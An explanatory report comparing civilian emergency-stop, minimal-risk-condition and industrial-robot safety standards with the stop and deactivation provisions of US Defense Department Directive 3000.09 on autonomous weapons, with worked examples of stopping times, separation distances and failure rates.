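# Civilian emergency-stop and minimal-risk-condition standards as models for deactivating weapons

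## What military policy asks of a weapon that must be stopped

An emergency stop, such as the red button on factory equipment, lets a person halt a machine with a single action when something goes wrong. Engineers have spent decades writing standards for how these stops work, what condition they leave the machine in, and how a manufacturer proves that they will work. Industrial robots have their own version of these standards. Automated cars have a related idea, the minimal risk condition, which is the stable, stopped condition a vehicle reaches when its trip cannot or should not continue. Armed forces are developing and fielding weapons that can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, and American policy requires some means of stopping them. That policy contains far less engineering detail than the rules for a conveyor belt, so civilian standards are an obvious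 place to look for what it lacks.

### The wording of the American directive

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover mines. The first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, counted the 2023 text as its first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

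The strongest language on stopping in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is in its list of ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle says the department will build AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A separate paragraph on operator controls requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", and senior officials must verify those procedures before they approve certain autonomous weapons for fielding. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator.

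The "governable" wording comes from a longer draft. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, recommendations from a panel that advised the secretary of defense, called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The secretary adopted a shorter version in February 2020 that omitted "human or automated" and "escalatory". The first omission matters more for designing the stop, because civilian engineers treat stops started by a person and stops started by a sensor as different functions with different requirements. The Board's draft mentioned both kinds, while the adopted principle is compatible with either one alone.

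The directive's glossary defines neither "disengage" nor "deactivate". The natural reading is that disengaging means breaking off a current action or attack, though the system may stay powered, and that deactivating means making a deployed weapon unable to select or attack targets until a person re-enables it. A drone that abandons one target and searches for another has disengaged but has not been deactivated. Because the principle joins the two words with "or", a weapon that could only disengage would arguably comply.

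The principle also applies only to AI capabilities, a term the glossary does not define. An autonomous weapon running on older, hand-written targeting rules would still need the activation and deactivation procedures, but the duty to be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system might not apply to it. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not include an override either. Only the "operator-supervised" subset must let an operator step in and end an engagement.

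For that subset, the directive comes closest to setting a time limit by requiring that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An engineer could turn this into a deadline for a particular weapon by working out how fast the damage accumulates. The directive itself sets no numerical deadline, and it does not specify the condition in which a stopped weapon must end up or the probability with which the stop must succeed. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in general, so numbers may well exist in programme documents or classified requirements.

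Two further details affect how far the wording can be relied on. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will"; a Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide and denied any change of intent. The glossary entry on failure matters more. Under that entry, minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Stopping a factory machine unnecessarily loses the owner some output, but the drafters evidently worried that a weapon too ready to stop would be useless. The same worry applies to any civilian rule that makes stopping the default.

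The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still called the update pending in late July. The deadline fell on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no reissued directive appears to be public, though one may exist, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can examine.

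The memorandum gives some idea of what the next directive must accommodate. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That action could include a stop, though the definition does not mention one. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval. Because a stop command disables a weapon, the next directive will have to ensure that the operator, and no one else, can issue one.

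### The steps of a stop

Stopping is a sequence of steps, and a design can be excellent at one step and useless at the next. The table below lists seven steps, illustrates them with the example of a conveyor belt that has caught a worker's sleeve, and compares the 2023 directive with each one.

| Step | On the conveyor | In Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | A colleague sees the caught sleeve | Operators get feedback on system status; no list of faults that must lead to a stop |
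| Decide | The colleague chooses to press the button | Trained operators decide; the weapon itself must break off, or get operator input, when it cannot meet the limits of an engagement |
| Send the command | The button opens an electrical circuit | General duties on cybersecurity and tampering; no rule for a lost link |
| Act on it | The motor loses power and a brake closes | No time limit |
| Reach an end state | The belt stands still | No end state |
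| Hold it | The button stays latched and the belt cannot move | No provision |
| Restart | Someone frees the sleeve, resets the button and gives a separate start command | Clear procedures to activate functions; no rule on who may re-enable a stopped weapon, or after what checks |

The directive is most detailed in the top rows of the table, where the operator watches and decides. It contains almost nothing for the fourth row and below, where civilian standards have most of their content.

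The 2012 version of the directive had a lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no equivalent. The omission may be harmless, since a semi-autonomous weapon by definition engages only what an operator has selected. But it leaves the directive with no general requirement for what an uncrewed system does when it loses contact with its operator. This is a large gap for a weapon at long range, because the stop command travels over the same kind of link.

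Breaking the stop into steps also makes it possible to calculate the total stopping time by adding the times for detecting, deciding, sending, acting and settling into the end state. Suppose an operator needs three seconds to notice a wrong target and react, the link adds one second and the weapon needs one more to abort its attack. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time. If it was 200 metres from the target when the error became visible, the stop fails even though every component worked as designed.

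The risk of failure also grows with each step, because the stop succeeds only if every step does. If five steps each work 99 times in 100 and fail independently, the whole sequence works with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, so about one attempt in twenty fails. A requirement that operators have "clear procedures" covers only the steps that people carry out.

The directive already defines terms that could be used to write the missing rows. An "operating state" is a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move from one operating state to another. The directive uses both terms in its testing rules, which require testers to identify any new operating states after a software change and examine how the weapon behaves in them. It does not include a stop requirement in these terms, which would name one state as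 harmless and require a path to it from every other state within a set time.

### Safe states, and machines that cannot simply stop

A stop should leave a system in what engineers call a safe state, one in which it poses no unreasonable risk. Which state is safe depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A level conveyor is usually safe without power, but a loaded conveyor on a slope may run backwards when the motor cuts out, so it needs a brake or a backstop before "power off" counts as safe. If the belt has already pulled in someone's arm, stopping it prevents further injury but doesn't free the person.

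Much of the civilian literature concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. A light beam that stops a conveyor belt when a hand interrupts it is an example, because it protects people only if the sensor, wiring, logic and brake all work. A steel cover bolted over the conveyor's rollers also makes the machine safer, but it falls outside functional safety because it has no control system. Every weapon stop that relies on a command or on software is a functional safety problem.

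The conveyor is a fail-safe system. Because stopping is safe, the designer can arrange for faults to stop the conveyor, so even frequent failures would be harmless. A broken wire opens the same circuit as the button, and a spring closes the brake when the power fails.

An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by cutting power to everything, because it would fall. Its control system must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that some function continues after a fault, at least long enough for a landing. Designers achieve this by duplicating equipment, which adds weight, cost and complexity.

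An armed drone's flight controls need to be fail-operational, while its weapon release could be fail-safe, with any fault or loss of authority blocking release. This is a reason to distinguish "disengage" and "deactivate" from "switch off", since an operator may be able to take away a drone's ability to attack and leave it flying home. The separation is harder for a munition that is itself the warhead, because it carries its explosive wherever it comes down. Deactivating a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles protects friendly aircraft it has mistaken for missiles, but exposes the crew to real ones. During an attack, every state of that gun may pose an unreasonable risk to someone.

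Duplication is the standard remedy where a function must not fail, but it is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts or units at once. Contaminated fuel, for example, can stop both of an aircraft's engines. Suppose a stop has two channels, either of which is enough on its own, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause. The chance of losing both is then roughly 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, about fifty times higher. Safety engineers call that 5 per cent the beta factor, and much certification work consists of arguing that it is small because the channels have separate cable routes, different suppliers or different operating principles.

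On a factory floor, shared causes of failure include heat, oil, power surges and mistakes in common software. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattack and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of weapon failure. An enemy chooses such causes because they affect many units together. A jammer that blocks the stop command to one drone may block it to every drone in the area, and two radio channels in the same band would fail together. A beta factor estimated from accidental failures is therefore a poor guide to shared failures in a system under deliberate attack.

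### Civilian rules that leave weapons out

None of the civilian regimes automatically applies to weapons. ISO 10218-1:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, excludes military and defence uses from its scope, along with others such as law enforcement, medicine and space. Article 2(2) of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, including firearms, and machinery specially designed and built for military or police purposes. The 2006 Machinery Directive already had both exclusions in Article 1(2).

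The EU AI Act has a slightly different test. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that someone markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever the type of organisation. Dual-use products therefore remain partly covered. A company that sells the same navigation software to a farm-machinery maker and to an army must comply with the Act for the farm sale. In Recital 24, the legislators explain that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. These reasons concern legal authority, and the legislators did not argue that the Act's engineering requirements would fail on a weapon.

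A defence ministry could already write a civilian stop requirement into a contract. The American directive ties weapon design to a military system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to which such a requirement could be attached. The scope clauses of the civilian standards are less of an obstacle than an assumption most of them make, that everyone near the machine wants the stop to work. The directive requires confidence that a weapon will function against "adaptive adversaries", and an adversary may want to block the stop on a weapon that has gone astray, or to trigger it on one that is working properly.

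## The emergency stop on factory machines

Two international standards contain most of the rules for an emergency stop. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines the ways in which a machine can stop. ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the emergency stop itself, whether electricity, compressed air or hydraulic fluid drives the machine. The third and current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, with a 2021 amendment, and moved a draft of the seventh edition to the next stage in February 2026. *EN 60204-1* (2018) is the European version of the 2016 edition, without the amendment.

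### Three ways to stop a spindle

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the machine's actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce motion) lose power immediately. In a category 1 stop, they keep power while the machine comes to rest under control, then lose it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. According to a note in *EN 60204-1*, to remove power it can be enough to remove whatever produces torque or force, for example by opening a clutch, so the rest of the machine's electronics can stay on.

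Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* describes how a drive, the electronic unit that powers a motor, carries out the same categories. For category 0, the drive disables its power electronics immediately. For category 1, it slows the motor to a standstill and then disables the electronics. For category 2, it slows the motor and then applies a holding torque.

The stop category also affects what happens to the load. After a category 0 stop, the motor can't produce torque, so outside forces determine how the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO* names gravity and friction. For example, a vertical slide carrying a heavy tool may drop unless a mechanical brake holds it.

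A heavy cutting spindle turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute might take two minutes to stop through friction alone, but ten seconds if its drive brakes it. If the speed falls steadily, the number of turns before it stops is half the starting speed multiplied by the stopping time.

| Stop category | Power to the motor | Time to standstill | Turns before standstill | Once the spindle is still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
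| 0 | Off at once | 2 minutes | 3,000 | No torque |
| 1 | On during braking, then off | 10 seconds | 250 | No torque |
| 2 | On throughout | 10 seconds | 250 | Motor holds the spindle in place |

The spindle is invented, but ten seconds is realistic. Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, gives it as the limit for braked woodworking machines in its *Woodworking safety information sheet* (2018), unless stopping that fast would damage the machine or increase the risk of injury. The trade publication TTJ puts the acceptable time at 30 to 35 seconds for some large saws that may not withstand harder braking.

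A Category 0 stop leaves the cutter on this spindle dangerous for twelve times as long, though it may sound like the most decisive stop. *Braking*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, attributes many serious hand injuries to workers touching tools that were still running down, sometimes after someone had switched the machine off and left it.

Workers can also turn a braked stop into a category 0 stop by mistake. Many woodworking machines brake by feeding direct current into the motor's windings. If a worker switches off such a machine at the isolator, which disconnects it from the mains, the brake loses power before the machine has stopped. HSE's *Frequently asked questions* reports that this has caused accidents while machines were coasting to a stop.

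A single setting can have the same effect. The robot controller described in Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* normally keeps motor power on for half a second after an emergency stop signal so that the motors can brake. If an administrator sets that delay to zero, the controller disables the power relay within a millisecond, and an axis without a mechanical brake may coast a significant distance.

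Category 1 relies on the drive to brake the spindle, and the drive may be the part that has failed. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled stop in its category 1 sequence as not safety-relevant, so a designer should not count on it for protection. If the braking fails, a timer can still remove the power, but the spindle then coasts as it would in category 0.

### Why an emergency stop ends with the power off

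*EN 60204-1* allows any of the three categories for ordinary stops, but only category 0 or category 1 for the emergency stop. This is probably because a category 2 stop leaves the motor powered, so the spindle stays still only while the drive works properly. A faulty position sensor or a software error could start it turning again while someone has a hand inside the machine. Category 0 and category 1 stops both end with power removed from the motor, so neither fault can move the spindle.

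The standard makes an exception where removing power would create additional risks. The machine may then make a controlled stop and keep its power on, provided that it monitors its own standstill and removes the power if it starts to move. This is close to a category 2 stop with this safeguard added. A motor holding a heavy part in the air might qualify. But the final removal of power must not create a hazard either, so the designer still needs something, such as a mechanical brake, to hold the part when the power is removed.

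The machine's designer chooses the category based on a risk assessment, a systematic review of how the machine could hurt people. For the spindle above, the designer would choose category 1. For a light conveyor that stops almost at once without power, category 0 is simpler and less can go wrong. A standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over ISO 13850 where their requirements differ.

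ISO requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to consider the effects of the button before pressing it. The designer therefore has to consider those effects in advance and plan any shutdown sequence the machine needs.

### The button, the latch and the reset

A single human action must start an emergency stop. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time for a menu or a confirmation prompt. According to a European Commission document on stop devices, the button should also be quick to find, because a split-second reaction may be crucial.

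The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Otherwise a running program or a start command from another panel could keep the machine moving. However, under ISO 13850 the emergency stop may not impair functions that free trapped people or suppress fires, or make other safety functions less effective. The standard gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a steel workpiece in place and may have to stay on during the stop. If the chuck released it while the machine was still turning, the workpiece could fly off.

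After someone presses the button, the stop command must last until someone resets it by hand. If it ended when the person let go, the next start command could restart the machine while the danger remained. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), introduced the requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching, and the 2015 edition replaced it. The 2006 text also required "direct opening action", in which the movement of the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts. A design that relied on a spring to separate them could fail if the spring broke. If the device developed a fault, producing the stop command had priority over holding it.

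Resetting the button must not start the machine. It only allows a restart, which requires a separate start command. Under *EN 60204-1*, a person must reset the stop by hand at the device where it began, and the machine cannot restart until every pressed device has been reset. Someone therefore has to go to the place where a colleague saw the danger. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 also requires the machine's instructions to tell users to look for the cause before releasing the button, according to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide that quotes the standard at length.

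IDEC points out that ISO 13850 requires an intentional reset but does not require safeguards against a mistaken one, such as when a worker releases the button without noticing that someone else is still inside the machine. Factories used to deal with this with buttons that only a key could release, but the standard's 2015 edition discourages them because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person to hit it. IDEC sells buttons on which each worker can hang a personal padlock, and recommends using those instead.

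A padlock on an emergency stop makes a mistaken reset harder, but according to a note in ISO 13850, the emergency stop does not count as a way of preventing unexpected start-up. The machine's main disconnecting switch gives stronger protection during maintenance, and IDEC's *Group Safety Standards IEC60204-1* lists a lockable "off" position among the requirements for that switch.

The remaining rules help people find and reach the button. The button must be red, with a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text or symbol. IDEC explains that people react faster to the colours than to words, and a label in an unfamiliar language may make someone hesitate. Arrows that show how to release the button should nearly match its colour, so that nobody mistakes them for instructions on how to press it.

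Each operator station needs a stop device unless the risk assessment shows otherwise. Other suitable places include entrances, exits and loading areas. Hand-operated buttons should sit between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform. Because a button within easy reach can be bumped by accident, the preferred solution in the standard is to move it away from busy routes. Since 2015 the standard has allowed a protective collar around the button only where other measures are impracticable.

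### Several machines on one line

Factories often link machines into a line, so the designer has to decide how much of the line each button stops. ISO 13850 calls the section of machinery that a stop device covers its "span of control". The default is the whole machine. A designer may divide a line into several spans when stopping everything could create additional hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily. In a bakery, for example, if a jam at the packing machine also stopped the conveyor that carries bread out of the oven, the bread might catch fire.

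Dividing the line makes the button harder to use, because someone now has to pick the right one. This fits badly with the principle that nobody should have to think about the effects before pressing. Several conditions in the standard reduce the problem:

- People must be able to recognise, at the button, what it stops, preferably from its position or a pictogram, without reading a text.
- They must be able to associate the button readily with the hazard.
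- Pressing it must not create or increase a risk in any span, including the ones that keep running.
- Stopping one span must not prevent someone from stopping another.

When setting the boundaries of an emergency-stop button's span of control, designers must consider the machine's layout and what a person at the button can see, hear or smell. Spans may overlap, so a button between two machines could stop both.

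### Why the button comes after the guards

Both standards classify the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure, and ISO 13850 forbids its use as a substitute for safeguards, mainly because it takes time to notice the danger, press the button and bring the machine to rest. Even with braking, the example spindle makes another 250 turns, too late to protect a person whose hand has already touched the cutter. A fixed guard keeps the hand from reaching the cutter. An automatic protective stop, which a sensor or an opened guard triggers, at least removes the human reaction time.

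ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An example might be a machine that completes its dangerous movement faster than anyone can react. Its designer would have to remove the hazard or enclose it.

*EN 60204-1* takes a similar approach to emergency switching off, a separate function that disconnects the electrical supply, mainly to protect people from electrical hazards. Switching off always causes a category 0 stop. If a machine cannot tolerate that, the standard suggests better basic protection against electric shock, so that the machine does not need emergency switching off.

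An emergency stop that people rarely use can also fail without anyone noticing. For this reason, the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 called for designers to consider periodic testing. The 2015 edition requires the parts of the control system that carry out the stop to meet at least reliability grade c on a scale of performance levels from a to e, or an equivalent grade under a parallel standard.

### When the signal is lost or the button is dead

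A broken wire stops a wired machine. For radio or infrared control stations, *EN 60204-1* instead requires the control system to check automatically, continuously or at suitable intervals, that the station can still control the machine, and to display the result. If a weak signal or low battery threatens that control, the operator must get a warning before losing it. If control is lost for a set time, the machine must stop automatically. Deliberately disabling a station while it is in control also triggers this stop.

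The designer bases the time limit on the risk assessment. A very short limit would stop production at every burst of interference, while a long one would let the machine keep running with nobody in control. With a limit of half a second, a vehicle moving at one metre per second travels half a metre before it begins to brake. An immediate stop is sometimes hazardous, and according to a note in *EN 60204-1*, the machine may then have to go to a predetermined state before stopping.

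When the signal returns, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. Restoring the link, or restoring power to the radio equipment after a failure, must not cancel an earlier emergency stop. If someone triggered that stop from a portable station, the instructions must tell users to reset it only when they can see that the reason for the stop has gone.

Portable stations bring a further risk. A teaching pendant, the handheld unit a technician uses to program a robot, may have its own red emergency stop button. After someone unplugs the pendant, the button no longer works but looks the same. A person who presses the button in an emergency may lose several seconds before realising that the machine is still running.

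The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 gave only general advice to avoid confusing active and inactive devices. The 2015 edition, as quoted by IDEC, requires that at least one working emergency stop always be available on the machine itself. The designer must also do at least one of three things: make the button light up when it is active, cover it when it is inactive, or provide proper storage for the detached station. Storage is probably the weakest of these, since it works only if people remember to put the station away. *EN 60204-1* also prohibits relying on a portable station as the only way to start an emergency stop.

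### What the rules take for granted

These rules are designed for machines that nobody is attacking. *EN 60204-1* requires measures, such as coded transmission, to stop a machine from responding to the wrong transmitter, and portable stations need a key switch or an access code to prevent unauthorised use. These measures protect against a neighbouring machine's radio or a colleague without permission, but a saboteur with a jammer could still stop the machine by blocking the signal for long enough. In most factories this would mean lost production, and people could still use the emergency stop on the machine itself. The requirements for cableless control include no test of whether a stop command gets through when someone is trying to block it.

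The drafters also assume that stopping is nearly always safer than carrying on. The provisions for magnetic chucks and predetermined states show that they knew some machines cannot simply be switched off. But those provisions concern how a machine should stop, which a designer can usually decide in advance because a factory machine's surroundings change little. The person at the button never has to judge whether to stop the machine. This rule is sensible only where stopping a machine rarely leaves anyone worse off.

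Anyone nearby may press the button. ISO 13850 requires stop devices to be directly accessible to the operator and to others who could need them, and a fixed button works for whoever presses it, even a visitor who has never seen the machine before. Factories can accept this because the people around a machine have little reason to stop it maliciously, and because a mistaken press usually does no more than spoil a part and interrupt production for a few minutes.

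## How industrial robots stop and how the stop is proven

Robots are harder to stop safely than conveyors because a robot's arm moves quickly in several directions and people regularly enter its workspace to load parts or teach it a new task. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, therefore emphasizes automatic stops more than the emergency-stop button.

The 2025 edition has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot alone, meaning the arm, its controller and the equipment for programming it. It calls the robot an incomplete machine because its maker can't know whether a customer will fit it with a soft gripper or a welding gun. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished installation, from design and commissioning to disposal.

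### Four stopping functions

| Function | What starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Ends all hazardous machine functions |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a light curtain or a switch on a gate | Ends the hazardous functions that the safeguard controls |
| Normal stop | An operator, for example at the end of a shift | Stops the robot safely, for instance without dropping its load |
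| Monitored standstill | The control system, once the robot is still | Checks that the robot stays still while its motors have power |

*The new standards for industrial robots*, by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, explains that the protective stop is narrower than the emergency stop. If a scanner detects someone beside the arm, the arm must stop, but a conveyor at the far end of the installation may be able to keep running.

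Many of the sensors that start a protective stop are separate products, so the robot needs somewhere to connect them. The 2011 edition already required at least one protective stop function for external devices, according to the OPC Foundation, which publishes data-exchange standards for industry. On one arm described in Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the robot's own controller also starts a protective stop if the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls develop a fault. The controller then cuts the power at once (stop category 0) and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A designer who has checked only that path for obstacles could miss a collision during the stop.

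A technician who programs the robot from inside its workspace holds a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder. A startled technician might do either without deciding to stop the robot.

Monitored standstill suits work in which a person approaches often, such as placing a part in the gripper every minute. In the older version described in Robotics Center's *Safety-Rated Monitored Stop*, the robot can start moving again without a manual reset when the person leaves. This is safe only if the sensors detect everyone inside. Where a person could be completely inside the protected space, ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, requires additional measures against a restart. One is to put the reset control where nobody can reach it from inside, unless other sensors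 monitor the space.

### What changed after 2011

*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 Part 1 required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. Roberta Nelson Shea led the committee that revised the standard and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots. The change in actual robots is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, since she says careful readers could already find many of the new requirements implied in the old text. But she also expects every manufacturer to have gaps to fill.

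According to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), an article in KANBrief, a German journal on workplace safety standards, the committee's final drafts include an annex that states the event that triggers each function and the result the function must produce. This format may be more useful to someone drafting a weapon requirement than the number of functions.

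The contents list of CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European version of Part 1, includes two functions that limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. A heavy load or a fully extended arm makes a robot harder to stop. A controller with such a limit can slow the robot so that it never moves too fast to stop within the time or distance allowed.

The normal stop is new as a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose of the normal stop is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the most convenient way to stop a robot at the end of a shift, workers will press it when nothing is wrong. Their colleagues may then stop treating a pressed emergency stop as a sign of danger.

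The committee also added cybersecurity requirements. If an assessment finds that unauthorised access to the controller could endanger people, the manufacturer must take protective measures. The drafts that KANBrief described generally assumed that parts affecting starting, stopping or safety settings needed level 2 of the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity, and that level 1 was enough for the rest. They also allowed only one control station, local or remote, to be active at a time. Otherwise someone in an office could start an arm while a technician was working beside it.

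Reliability requirements have become more flexible since the 2011 edition, which required performance level d, the second-highest grade, for safety-related control functions in general. Part 2 now assigns each function a default grade, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for the protective stop but only c for the emergency stop.

The emergency stop probably has the lower grade because it only backs up the guards and sensors. An armed drone that can be stopped only by a command from its operator has no such first layer of protection, so grade c would be a poor choice for it.

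### How stopping time sets distance

A light curtain protects a worker only if the robot can stop before the worker reaches it. Until 2024, ISO 13855 expressed this as

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from the moment the sensor responds until the danger has ended. C allows for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor responds.

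For someone walking, K is 1,600 millimetres per second. A coarse sensor adds 850 millimetres to the distance because it may not detect an outstretched arm. If the robot stops in 0.5 seconds, the distance is 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 millimetres. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the distance is 3,250 millimetres. The slower stop therefore requires an extra 1.6 metres of floor on every side from which people can approach.

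The current edition keeps both constants but adds a term to the formula, which is now S = (K × T) + D + Z. D replaces C, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. *3D detection zone* (2026), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives the example of a camera-type sensor above a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. The smallest object the sensor reliably detects is 70 millimetres across, so the allowances for position error and detection total 120 millimetres, and the full distance is 1,450 millimetres. The same allowances would increase the two distances calculated above to 1,770 and 3,370 millimetres.

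The choice of sensor also makes a large difference in the insurers' example. A sensor that can detect an object 55 millimetres across will register a forearm before the whole arm has passed through. This reduces D from 850 to 388 millimetres and the total distance to 973 millimetres, a saving of 477. A person walks almost the same distance, 480 millimetres, during the robot's entire stopping time.

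The formula needs an additional term when the machine also moves towards the person. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives this term for a machine with known, constant braking. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, its controls take 0.2 seconds to respond and braking takes one second. It covers 300 millimetres before braking and 750 during braking. A person walking towards it covers another 1,920 millimetres in the same 1.2 seconds. With 850 millimetres added for the person's arm, the sensor has to detect the person at least 3.82 metres away, before any allowance for measurement error.

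These distances depend on assumed approach speeds, which ISO describes as proven in practice. But the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at four metres per second would travel two metres in the 0.5 seconds the first robot needs to stop, so they could cross the 1,650-millimetre separation and reach the robot before it stopped.

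Even so, the calculation gives the designer a requirement that someone else can check with a tape measure and a timer. Directive 3000.09 contains no equivalent calculation.

### What a performance level measures

The robot also has to stop reliably. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function mainly by its average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone. For example, if the contacts of a power switch weld together, the switch can no longer cut power to the motor. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count as dangerous.

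The last column of the table below converts the rates into failures across 10,000 machines that each run 4,000 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year across 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 400 to 4,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 120 to 400 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 to 120 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 40 |
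| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 to 4 |

Better components help reduce the rate, but the higher grades usually also need redundant channels. A robot might have two power switches in series, so that if one welds shut, the other can still cut the power and stop the arm. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required this kind of structure, known as category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function.

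Redundancy loses much of its value if nobody notices the first fault. Suppose each switch has a dangerous failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the first fault stays hidden for a working year of 4,000 hours, the chance that the second switch fails in the meantime is about one in 60. If the controller checks both switches and finds the fault within 16 hours, the chance falls to about one in 16,000. The check commonly uses a small auxiliary contact on each switch, which shows whether the main contacts have opened. If they haven't, the controller blocks the robot from restarting.

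Common-cause failures can still disable both channels together. ISO 13849-1 requires a redundant design to score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of measures against these failures. Designers earn points for measures such as separating the cables, using different technologies in the two channels, and protecting the channels from overvoltage, dirt and electromagnetic interference. The checklist is fairly crude, since it scores recognised precautions and does not measure how often common-cause failures occur.

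An engineer can grade a complete protective stop by adding the dangerous failure rates of its parts, because the stop fails if any part fails. If the sensor contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the logic 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the power switches and brakes 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. This falls within level d, provided that each part also meets the standard's other requirements for that level.

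For one machine running 4,000 hours a year, this means a dangerous failure about once in 700 years. A manufacturer with 10,000 such machines in use can comply fully with the standard and still expect about 14 dangerous failures of the protective stop a year.

Fourteen failures would not necessarily cause 14 injuries, because a failed stop hurts someone only if a person relies on it before anyone notices the fault. That could happen almost immediately if people walk up to the robot every few minutes, but if they enter once a month, a daily test would usually find the fault first.

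### Who checks the stop

In the European Union, the manufacturer does most of the checking. It assesses the risks, designs the safety functions, tests them and signs a declaration. Because the robot alone is an incomplete machine, its maker declares only that it is suitable for building into a complete one. The integrator is the company that completes the machine by adding the tool and installing the robot. It must assess the risks of the whole installation before declaring that the installation complies with the law and attaching the CE mark. A factory that buys a robot and sets it up itself takes on the same duties, though Nelson Shea warns that many such factories may not realise it.

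Following ISO 10218 is voluntary, but it makes the declaration easier to defend. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition, along with the current ISO 13855, to the list of standards that support the 2006 Machinery Directive. Authorities must presume that a machine built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. This benefit under the directive lasts only until 20 January 2027, when the 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the decision repeals the list.

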